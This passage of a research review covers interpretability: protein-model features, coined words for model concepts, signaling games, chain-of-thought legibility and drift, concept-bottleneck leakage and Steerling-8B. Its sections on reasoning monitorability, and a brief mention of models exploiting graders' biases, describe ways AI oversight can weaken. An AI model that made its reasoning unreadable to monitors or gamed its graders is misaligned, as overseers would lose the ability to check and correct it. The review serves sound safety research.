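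Across the layers, however, Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20 percent of the features. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead measures how many known concepts have a matching feature. In a small model with 8 million parameters, 15 to 20 percent of 476 concepts had one. In a model with 3 billion parameters, 48.9 percent did, so the larger model matched more of the concepts biologists already use. Even so, at most 13 percent of the features in its best autoencoder matched any of these concepts, since there were 20,480 features and only 2,677 matching pairs of feature and concept.

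Some of the remaining features may be unlabelled only because the databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short functional patterns contained only about 350 by 2025. Simon and Zou found one feature that responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a recognisable structure for which Swiss-Prot has no annotation.

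They also asked Claude to describe 1,200 features and then use the descriptions and database information to predict how strongly each feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation with the real responses was 0.72. The accuracy of a description was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (a correlation of 0.11). Many features that match no single concept can therefore still be described in existing biological words. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents annotated all 16,384 features of a larger model. Having a description for every feature doesn't show that every feature is meaningful, because a language model can also describe noise. Only tests like Claude's predictions can distinguish meaningful features from noise.

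Simon and Zou tested a few features by changing them. In collagen-like proteins, the amino acid glycine appears at every third position, and three features respond to this pattern. Raising any of them at one glycine made the model predict another glycine three positions later. Changing features for glycine in general affected only the changed position.

### Discoveries from unmatched features

The most convincing evidence of a concept new to people would be an unmatched feature that led to a discovery. Simon and Zou report several steps in that direction. One feature responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a known pattern. It was strongly active on a protein with no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed the pattern was there. Another feature revealed a missing label for a known type of enzyme domain, and outside databases again confirmed it. A third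 suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody had tested this when the paper came out.

The confirmed cases are therefore new facts about particular proteins, stated in terms biologists already had, and do not involve a new biological concept. They are useful, and they show that a feature can be more complete than the database used to score it.

The best-known DNA case is similar. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a feature associated with prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in the DNA of bacteria. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. It was active only in the prophage regions of some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. After some processing, it scored an average of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while a classifier built on Evo 2 scored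 0.680. The feature's score is impressive given that it formed without labels. But "prophage" describes only part of what the feature does, and its activity elsewhere may be an ordinary error or a response to a pattern that has no name.

### New words

Schut and colleagues taught with examples, which avoided having to name the concepts. They point out that any description in ordinary language will make a concept resemble ones that people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes more generally that people coin words for machine concepts they want to understand and for human concepts they want machines to grasp.

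The paper describes a way to teach such a word to a language model. Engineers add the word to the model's vocabulary, use it in otherwise normal prompts, and train the vector that represents it. The loss is low when the model's answer shows the intended concept. All other weights stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for flattery, incorrect answers, text length and more complex concepts, and found that the words controlled the model's output. They then asked the model what the words meant. Its explanation of the word for incorrect answers began "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check an explanation, they put it into the prompt and measured whether it produced the same behaviour as the word.

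Some of the model's synonyms make no sense to people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes the clearest case, a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to questions, the answers became much shorter.

A person can learn that "lack" shortens answers and use it reliably without understanding why it has that effect. The word's ordinary meaning would not help them guess what else it might do. "Lack" still passes the check that Hewitt and colleagues use, because the check only shows that a description works on the model. A separate test is needed to find out whether a reader understands the description.

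Most of these experiments also begin with a concept that people have, such as flattery, and give the model a word for it. It is harder to begin with a concept that only the model has (one in M − H) and give people a word for it.

### A new concept or a new combination

The chess study counts against the claim that people can read only what matches concepts they already hold. Four experts seem to have learned to find some moves they had missed, from a source that never used their vocabulary. The study does not settle whether they gained a new concept. Schut and colleagues define superhuman knowledge to include both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they already have. They say that the elements of the queen sacrifice were all familiar and only their combination in that position was new. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people largely in how much weight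 it gives to known factors, for example by giving less weight to material.

People learn most new concepts through concepts they already have. A child who can divide learns what a prime number is from a one-line definition, and "prime" is still new to that child because it picks out a group of numbers the child had never considered together. So the machine's idea could be new to people even if, as a sceptic might say, they understood it through familiar concepts, just as readers of the modular addition network needed trigonometry. A weaker claim, that people need suitable concepts before they can learn a machine's, fits both the prime number and modular addition examples. It implies that teaching can extend what people are able to read. The participants in the chess study already knew more of the relevant concepts than almost anyone.

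Researchers could look for the difference inside the network. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the directions that probes find for known concepts, and write the new vector as

v = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + … + r,

where r is whatever the known directions can't supply. If r is small, the concept is a reweighting of familiar ones. If r is large, the researchers can teach a student network with examples chosen for r alone and see whether it still improves. Schut and colleagues drew a graph that links their concept to known ones such as control of space, but a link does not measure how much is left over. A large r would not be conclusive either, because the list of known concepts is never complete and a combination need not be a simple sum.

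An experiment on people could test the same thing more directly. One group of strong players would study a concept's examples, as the grandmasters did. A second would get only written advice in existing chess terms, such as "provoke a weakness near the king before you give up material". A third would study random positions from AlphaZero's games, to show how much of any improvement comes from learning to expect strange moves. All three would then solve new puzzles on that concept and on others. If the written advice worked as well as the examples, existing chess terms were enough to teach the concept. If only the first group improved, and only on the concept it studied, it would have learned something that the advice left out. The researchers could then let those players coin a word for it and see whether they could teach it to someone else.

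## Whether a code that works can be read

AlphaZero's training never required anyone else to understand what it learned. When one learner has to send information to another, the receiver must be able to use the messages, so people might also find them easier to read. The simplest test is a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to study how signals could acquire meanings without prior agreement.

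### Two players and four urns

A sender sees which of two states the world is in, 1 or 2, and sends one of two signals, A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. If the act matches the state, both players get a reward. Otherwise neither gets anything.

In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues studied players who learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each starts with an A ball and a B ball. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with a 1 ball and a 2 ball. In every round, each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, acts on it and puts it back. After a success, each player adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. After a failure, nothing changes. Players therefore choose each option with probability proportional to the reward it has earned. *Compositional Understanding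 in Signaling Games* (2025) describes this rule as a common choice in such models.

A game might begin like this:

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Result | Balls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 | Success | An A to the sender's urn for state 2, and a 2 to the receiver's urn for A |
| 2 | 1 | A | 2 | Failure | None |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 | Success | A B to the sender's urn for state 1, and a 1 to the receiver's urn for B |

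Before round 1, the players have a 1/2 chance of success in either state. The first success makes A a worse signal for state 1, because the receiver now answers A with act 2 two times out of three. In state 1, the chance of a success is now 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 using A and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 using B, so the next ball added for state 1 is more likely to be a B. After round 3, the chance of success in either state is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

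Swapping A and B throughout the game would change nothing, so "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2" are equally good codes. To follow the choice between them, Argiento and colleagues use the quantity

Q = x₁ₐ·x₂ᵦ − x₁ᵦ·x₂ₐ,

where x₁ₐ is the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and so on. Q starts at 0. It is −0.04 after round 1 and −0.08 after round 3, and the two perfect codes lie at 0.25 and −0.25. Whenever Q is positive, its expected change is positive too, and whenever it is negative, its expected change is negative, until the players reach a perfect code. A small accidental lead therefore tends to grow, as in the competition model with strong suppression.

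Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 100 percent. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, each code emerges with probability 1/2. The players need no plan and need not know that they are communicating.

### More states and unequal odds

This guarantee holds for two equally likely states. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the same learning rule with more states, and with as many signals and acts as states. After a million plays with three states, about 10 percent of runs had failed to approach a perfect code, compared with 22 percent with four states and 59 percent with eight.

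In every three-state failure, two signals stood for one state and the third signal stood for the other two, so the receiver had to guess between those two states. The players succeeded two thirds of the time, and neither could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Simulations could not establish whether such codes can last forever, because this kind of learning converges slowly. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved that they can in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011). Expected success rises on average as the game goes on, but the players have a positive chance of settling on any arrangement in which a state with several signals shares none of them with another state.

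Failure is more likely when some states occur more often than others. When one of three states occurred 80 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each, none of Barrett's 100 runs reached a perfect code. In 37 of them, the success rate was 80 percent, which a receiver could get by ignoring the signals and always choosing the act for the common state.

Changing the learning rule can help or hurt. With four states, removing a ball after each failure reduced the failure rate from 22 percent to under 1 percent. With eight states, the same change reduced the share of runs in the highest band of success from 41 to 19 percent. So whether feedback produces a good code depends partly on details the designer chooses.

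### What an observer needs

An observer who sees only the signals cannot read even a perfect code. From a record such as "B, A, A, B", they cannot tell which of the two codes the players use, and a longer record doesn't help. If they also see the states, they can work out what every signal means after two rounds, but only if they can tell the states apart.

Suppose the states are two kinds of mushroom that look identical to the observer. The sender signals A for one and B for the other, and the receiver picks only the first kind. The observer can learn that A leads to picking and infer that the mushrooms differ in some way that matters. This gives them a reason to look for the difference, perhaps by smell. The code can therefore help someone find a new concept, but they have to examine the mushrooms to learn what it is.

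The categories in a successful code may also be less natural than they look. Barrett describes a version of the game in which the players develop terms, a grammar based on word order, and a division of the states into categories at the same time. The resulting language seems to reflect natural kinds, but its categories exist only because using them was rewarded. They may often match Wentworth's preferred ontology, but the game does not guarantee it.

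### Languages invented by neural networks

By 2017, several teams had reported that neural networks rewarded for cooperating could invent languages that people could interpret. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) investigated when this happens. Their world had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One network, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, had to report two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. The questioner then gave its report. The symbols had no meaning at the start, and the only feedback was whether the report was right.

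The researchers trained the networks on 80 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest. They were looking for a compositional language, in which separate symbols stand for separate attributes and values. All three versions of the game led to perfect scores on the training objects:

| Restrictions | Language that developed | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 symbols each | The answerer ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols | 25.6% |
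| 3 questions and 12 answers | The first question named a pair of attributes, and the two answers together named a pair of values | 38.5% |
| 3 questions and 4 answers, and the answerer had no memory | Each question named one attribute, and each answer named one value of it | 74.4% |

The middle result is the most surprising, because three questions and twelve answers are exactly enough to give each attribute and each value its own symbol. But two rounds with twelve possible answers each allow 144 combinations, and the networks needed only 16 for any pair of attributes. They used an arbitrary set of combinations in which the second answer could not be interpreted without the first.

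Without a memory, the answerer could not coordinate its two answers, so each had to make sense as a reply to the question just asked. The questioner then used X for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. The answer "1" meant blue after X and triangle after Y. Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory at the same time, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Removing the memory probably mattered a good deal, since even four possible answers per round allow 16 combinations over two rounds, enough for another arbitrary code.

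The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They had built a world with three attributes of four values each, and a readable language appeared when they allowed three questions and four answers. Feedback on outcomes produced the dictionary, but the researchers had matched the number of questions and answers to their own categories.

The scores suggest that compositional codes generalise better to new combinations, although the test set contained only about 13 objects. But a code can generalise without being readable. Suppose colours and shapes are each numbered from 0 to 3, and the sender's first symbol is colour plus shape, modulo 4, while its second is the shape. A receiver that has learned to subtract the second symbol from the first, modulo 4, can recover the colour of any object, including new combinations, even though the first symbol alone doesn't stand for a colour or a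 shape. A code needs a regular rule to generalise, but it is readable only if that rule follows the reader's categories or the reader can work it out.

### Reasoning that starts in human language

Language models start with a code that people can already read. Many of them write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning that comes before the answer. Developers often improve this with outcome training, which rewards the model when its final answer is correct and ignores how it wrote the reasoning. (The technical name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

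Such a model resembles players whose urns begin full of balls for one code. Argiento and colleagues note that if the urns start out unequal, the players still settle on one of the two codes, but the two are no longer equally likely. Starting with more balls for the human code makes that code more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it. A language model also uses its own reasoning, so it can succeed even if no one else understands the text.

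The first well-known problems appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers reported in 2025 that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages improved readability but lowered performance. Performance does not have to fall, though. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that completely stopped keeping to one language when only accuracy was rewarded. Rewarding consistency as well fixed this without reducing accuracy. Language mixing is also a mild problem, since bilingual people do it too and a reader who knows both languages can follow it.

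A harder problem is language drift, in which words lose their usual meanings or sentences stop following ordinary grammar. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, analyse it mathematically. For a question x, the model's chance of giving the answer y is

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) · π(z | x),

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text z. Outcome training rewards only this total, so a readable text and an unreadable one that lead to the right answer equally often are worth the same. Sullivan and Koller measure drift as the average of

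D_KL(P_human ‖ π),

a quantity that is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and grows without limit as the model gives less and less probability to things people would write. They prove that outcome training allows unlimited drift. Training a model to imitate worked solutions, reasoning included, keeps drift below a fixed limit.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers will have to accept increasing drift to keep improving their models. This conclusion is too strong, because their measure covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 percent of the time. A model that reasons exactly as they do but is right 99 percent of the time has a drift of at least 0.14. At 99.99 percent, the minimum is 0.60, and it keeps rising as the errors disappear. Sullivan and Koller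 acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can produce the effect, but argue that the meaning of the reasoning must then have changed. However, drift could also rise because a model writes, in clear English, correct reasoning that people seldom think of.

Their experiments are better evidence about readability. They trained three small models on grade-school maths problems, either on outcomes or on worked solutions, with five random seeds for each method. They then cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and asked three other small models to guess its final answer without seeing the question. Reasoning from the outcome-trained Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow than reasoning from the versions trained on solutions. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

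Sullivan and Koller think the reason is that Qwen already knew how to solve many of the problems. Before training, it got 61 percent right if either its first or its last answer counted, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma started below 10 percent and had to find new methods. With only three models, other differences between them could also explain the result. The readers were small language models, so a person might have found the same texts easier or harder to read.

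Outcome-trained Llama and Gemma models also had more trouble than solution-trained ones reading the reasoning from other runs of the same training. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that each run drifts in its own direction, much as separate pairs of players settle on different codes. It could also mean that the reasoning had become less informative for every reader. Testing how well each model could read its own reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

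### How readable the reasoning of larger models is

Larger models scored well for readability in a test by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model grade reasoning from 0, for gibberish or the wrong language, to 4, for text that a person could easily follow. They counted only difficult problems that the models had solved. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 97 and 99.9 percent of the maximum, and no text scored below 2. To check the grader, the researchers gave it deliberately garbled reasoning, and the scores fell to between 0 and 50 percent.

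These results show that outcome training does not always produce gibberish, but they do not isolate its effect, because developers may also train the reasoning text directly. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* points out that DeepSeek-R1, for instance, learned from readable examples that its developers added to correct the problems of R1-Zero.

A text can also be clear and still leave out steps that a reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening parts of about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, though the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but came eleventh for helpfulness, although Emmons and colleagues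 had given it 99.7 percent for legibility. Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third in accuracy and came first for helpfulness. The study compared finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show that more outcome training made any model's reasoning less helpful.

Early in outcome training, a model's reasoning can become a more faithful and informative record of its computation. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examines reports of this effect and finds that it depends strongly on the data, and that varied examples and practice at following instructions are important.

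The strangest reasoning comes from OpenAI's models, such as o3, which wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about the cause. Some think wording drifts by default because outcome training does not reward ordinary English. Critics reply that many other developers' models, including some more capable ones, write much more readable reasoning, so they suspect a flaw in OpenAI's training or a poor starting point. The first group answers that the other developers may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable. The critics object that if this explanation can be applied to every readable model, no observation could count against the theory.

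Training a model's reasoning directly may also make it harder to read, which complicates both accounts. According to a commenter who worked on the analysis of o3, the model's most extreme repetitions came largely from safety training that acted directly on its reasoning text. Before that stage, the meanings of words had already drifted, but the text was much less repetitive.

Evidence from newer models is patchy. The same discussion quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports that 0.55 percent of that model's reasoning was in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 percent of GPT-5's. The foreign words often made sense in context. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* reports that illegible reasoning in that Anthropic model is "up somewhat from earlier models", mostly as dense or repetitive text with an occasional word in the wrong language.

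Some of the difficulty may come from pressure to be brief. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compared text from nine leading or near-leading models with human writing. The models used more constructions that readers find hard to process, such as nouns turned into verbs. Fine-tuning a model with a length penalty moved its language further from human writing. The study looked at model text in general, not only reasoning, but developers commonly penalise long reasoning too.

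Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has read a great deal of reasoning from OpenAI's models. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"), reports Schoen's finding that a few words, including "craft", "illusions" and "marinade", become far more frequent as training continues. Schoen estimates that they are close to their English meanings about a third of the time and otherwise too vague to interpret. "Craft" is an exception because it tends to appear when the model moves from working on a problem to composing its reply, a change that readers can see for themselves and match to the word. "Illusions" can appear in the middle of a maths problem with nothing nearby to explain it.

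## Whether built-in concepts keep their meaning, and what they cost

Words in a model's reasoning can drift from their usual meanings when training rewards only the answer. There is a similar risk for named variables in a concept bottleneck, because later layers can use any information in a variable's value, even information unrelated to the variable's name.

Suppose a model tells gulls from terns in photographs, and one of its variables is "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the true value is always 1 and says nothing about the species. But the concept detector outputs a probability, and it gives 0.94 for a typical tern and 0.91 for a typical gull, perhaps because a tern's wings stand out more. The later layers can then compute

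tern score = 200 · (has wings − 0.925),

which is +3 for the tern and −3 for the gull. Converted to probabilities in the usual way, these scores make the model 95 percent sure of the right species each time. Someone who reads "has wings: 0.91" learns that the bird probably has wings, but not that the number marks it as a gull.

Researchers call this leakage, and it can make an accurate correction lead to a wrong prediction. If a person changes the gull's 0.91 to 1 because the bird plainly has wings, the tern score jumps to 15 and the model becomes almost certain that the gull is a tern.

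### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the true concepts c give:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. If gulls and terns are equally common, the true value of "has wings" leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. If the exact score always separates them, it leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the true concepts.

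*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows how easily leakage arises. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to output the probabilities of "is a four" and "is a five". The true value of both concepts was always zero. A second network received only these two probabilities and classified the digit as odd or even. It should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent.

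This happens because a probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so it carries information about the image's position even when the image is clearly not a four. The "four" score was strongly correlated with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

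Mahinpei and colleagues found that meaningless concepts leak too. They defined concepts by random planes through the space of images, and leakage grew with the number of concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. If a linear rule can separate the classes in an image representation with d dimensions, a number of random concepts proportional to d will usually preserve the separation, because their scores in effect re-encode the image. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck's concepts matter to its task.

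### Remedies that only partly work

One remedy is to train the concept detector before it can learn anything about the final task, as the digit experiment already did. Another is to add spare units for whatever the named concepts miss. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent quantities, where the answer was yes if at least two were positive. Someone who knows the signs of only two can't tell the answer when they disagree, so the best possible AUC (the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) is 0.875. A model with units for only two of the concepts scored 0.999, so information about the third had passed through them. Adding a spare unit did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the named units still leaked.

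Removing correlations between the concept variables did not stop leakage either, since two uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 reduces leakage more, because 0.91 and 0.94 both become 1, but it also discards the model's uncertainty. Many rounded concepts together can still identify an image, as ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random rounded concepts captured more information than they had expected.

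*Concept Flow Models* proposes splitting the decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with its own few concepts. With m decision points, it would take about m times as many random concepts to separate the classes. This makes meaningless shortcuts harder but does not show that each concept matches its name.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* compared four designs, with one training run each. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052 for extra information about the answer, and a design with probabilistic concepts scored 0.108. Another scored 0.002 only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

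### Useful leakage and harmful corrections

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that useful models often need leakage, because designers can seldom list every concept that a task requires. On a bird-identification task with only 22 named concepts, a bottleneck with very little leakage was 47.6 percent accurate. A model with 500 additional unnamed units was 73.3 percent accurate and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

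Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed part holds the task information that the named concepts lack, and the information about each named concept stays in the part that a person edits. To encourage this, training adds an intervention loss, which is the error in the final answer after someone sets every named concept to its true value. With this loss, the leaky model improved as people corrected it. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the low-leakage model, compared with 2.0 without the loss.

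The intervention loss can even give meaning to units that had none. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons in an ordinary network and overwrote them with the true concept values during training, without penalising the network for predicting those concepts wrongly. The neurons still came to track the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.81. People had supplied the concepts, but the neurons took on their meanings through the network's use of the overwritten values.

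In practice, people correct only a few concepts. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two concepts whose true values are 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0.7 and 0.3. The errors cancel, so the answer is correct. Correcting 0.7 to 1 raises the answer to 1.3, and it stays wrong until someone also corrects 0.3 to 0.

Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) study such cases in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that a correction can do unlimited harm on average even when the second condition for benign leakage holds exactly and the first comes arbitrarily close to holding. The harm is unlimited partly because they measure it by squared error, which has no upper limit. In their experiments, corrections did more harm when the list of concepts was less complete, and the intervention loss did not reliably prevent harm from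 partial corrections. They therefore add a penalty whenever one more correction raises the expected error. Used with the intervention loss, this penalty substantially reduced the harm without lowering accuracy. Because the penalty applies to averages, a true correction can still worsen the answer in a particular case.

### Steerling-8B

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the details of Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model that splits each prediction into three parts. It has 8 billion parameters and learned by filling in hidden tokens. Just before it scores the possible words, a concept layer writes the activation vector as

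h = k + u + e.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, u is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed ones, and e is the remainder. A word's score depends linearly on h, so it splits into the same three parts. If the named concepts contribute 1.2 to the score for "stocks", the unnamed ones 2.0 and the remainder 0.4, the total is 3.6. Deleting a concept that contributed 0.5 lowers the score to exactly 3.1.

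This arithmetic gives a concept's exact contribution whether or not the concept's name is right. For example, the paper acknowledges that a variable called "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make its label incomplete.

Guide Labs generated the list of concepts automatically. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to passages from 6.6 million documents. Guide Labs grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that a language model judged incoherent. That model named the remaining clusters, and Guide Labs merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled 11 billion passages for training. Each label applies to a whole passage, so Steerling-8B had to learn which words expressed the concept.

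To check some of the names, annotators tried to name concepts themselves after seeing only the words most typical of each concept's passages. They found a recognisable concept 55 percent of the time and noise 17 percent of the time. Other annotators then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. These results support the names as descriptions of the text, but they do not test what information the model's variables carry.

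Guide Labs also tested how much help the variables need to keep their meaning. During training, it often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, so that later layers could not rely on anything extra in the predictions. In smaller test models, the team either kept doing this half the time or phased it out. Both versions did equally well on language tasks, but a language model also rated how well the words each concept promoted matched the concept's name. The version that kept the replacement reached about 3.7 out of 5, while the version that phased it out stalled near 2.6. Steerling-8B itself kept a score of 3.77 after a final stage in which the team did phase out the replacement, so the meanings can last once training has established them.

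Guide Labs puts the share of each prediction that passes through concepts at 87.6 percent. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the share for named ones alone must be lower. It also adds up the absolute sizes of contributions, so contributions that cancel still count. If the named concepts contribute +5 to a word's score, the unnamed ones −5 and the remainder +1, the concepts' share is 10/11, even though the whole score comes from the remainder.

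With the remainder included, the three parts add up to the original vector, so the layer blocks no information. Training randomly drops the remainder to discourage the model from using it. When Guide Labs removed the remainder entirely from a test model, performance fell sharply, and the team put it back.

### What the concepts cost

Steerling-8B's benchmark scores are close to those of older models of similar size and well below those of the better ones:

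| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six other models average 57.8, and each used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power. The comparison can't isolate how much the concepts lower performance, because the models also learned from different data. Guide Labs attributes part of the weakness on MMLU to hiding too many tokens late in training, a mistake unrelated to the concepts.

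Guide Labs' better evidence comes from smaller models trained with and without the concept layer on the same data. For ordinary next-word models, ten times more computing power cut the best loss by about 13 percent without concepts and 15 percent with them. For models of Steerling's type, the figures were about 11 and 15 percent. Guide Labs suggests that the models with concepts improved more because the concept layer holds back the smallest ones, where it takes up 89 percent of the parameters, compared with 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The faster improvement therefore may not mean that models with concepts would eventually overtake the others. The experiments show no sign of a penalty that grows with scale, but this distortion makes it hard to say how large the penalty is for a big model.

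The paper also reports that alignment with human concepts, again judged by the words each concept promotes, rises with scale. This is encouraging because no part of the training objective directly rewarded the match. But the increase was noisy, and during Steerling-8B's training the score peaked near 4 in the first third and then fell to 3.73. A variable can also promote all the right words and still leak. Guide Labs checks that the named and unnamed parts are nearly uncorrelated, but the digit researchers found leakage in uncorrelated variables too.

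Guide Labs develops models of this kind, and it designed and ran these tests itself. Since it has released Steerling-8B, an outside group could test for leakage as Mahinpei and colleagues did. The group would take passages in which a concept's true value is the same and check whether the concept's exact activation predicts something that its name does not cover.

### Concepts that nobody supplied

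Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies the model's 101,196 unnamed concepts by the words they promote. These concepts include typing errors and the distinction between written-out numbers and digits. On a measure of coherence computed from the model's representations, named concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and unnamed ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp and useful.

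This is evidence for emergence, because the model learned to represent typing errors without a label for them. But the designers had fixed the number of slots in advance at three times the number of named concepts, given each slot its own direction, and trained the slots to rebuild whatever the named concepts left out. The unnamed part therefore works much like a sparse autoencoder trained together with the model. Training determined what the designers' axes came to represent, as with the activation functions that Bird moved.

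Whether the named concepts helped is less clear. Guide Labs compares the discovered concepts with random neuron directions in other models, which are hard to read. A fairer comparison would be with autoencoder features from an ordinary model, or with a version of Steerling that had only unnamed slots. If typing errors got their own slot in that version too, the named concepts were unnecessary for that result.

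Another useful test would be to retrain the model from a different random start. Guide Labs argues that fixing the concepts in advance gives every run the same vocabulary, but that applies only to the named concepts. The discovered ones might vary from run to run, as autoencoder features often do.

### Fixing the form or the place

A designer who constrains only a network's form doesn't assign meanings to its units, so there are no built-in meanings to leak. The main example is OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are set to zero so that computations are easier to trace. In a fully connected network with 1,000 units per layer, each unit depends on all 1,000 units in the previous layer. If each unit keeps only five incoming connections, it depends on at most 125 units three layers back. The small circuits that OpenAI found for simple Python tasks rely on this sparsity.

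The loss of training efficiency is much larger than the one Guide Labs reports. Still, a researcher who had helped build the models called the online estimate of a 100- to 1,000-fold loss quite pessimistic, because the team had focused on making the method work at all and had not tried hard to make it efficient. The researcher doubted that the method would ever match the best ordinary training but thought the gap could shrink a lot. Even a readable model 100 times behind the frontier, or roughly one GPT generation, would be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence.

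Gradient routing, like the proposal to tag training data by topic, fixes where a network learns something but not what its code means. The designer decides which weights each training example may change:

w ← w − η · m(x) · ∂L/∂w,

where m(x) is 1 for the weights that example x may change and 0 for the rest. If examples about mathematics can change only one region, what the network learns from them collects there. One hope is that developers could then give feedback on mathematical research without changing how the model represents people, which would make it less likely to learn to exploit its graders' biases. Another is that they could leave out a whole ability, such as awareness of its own situation.

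A location can leak just as a name can. If some examples contain mathematics that nobody tagged, they can teach it to other regions.

### Training on the measure

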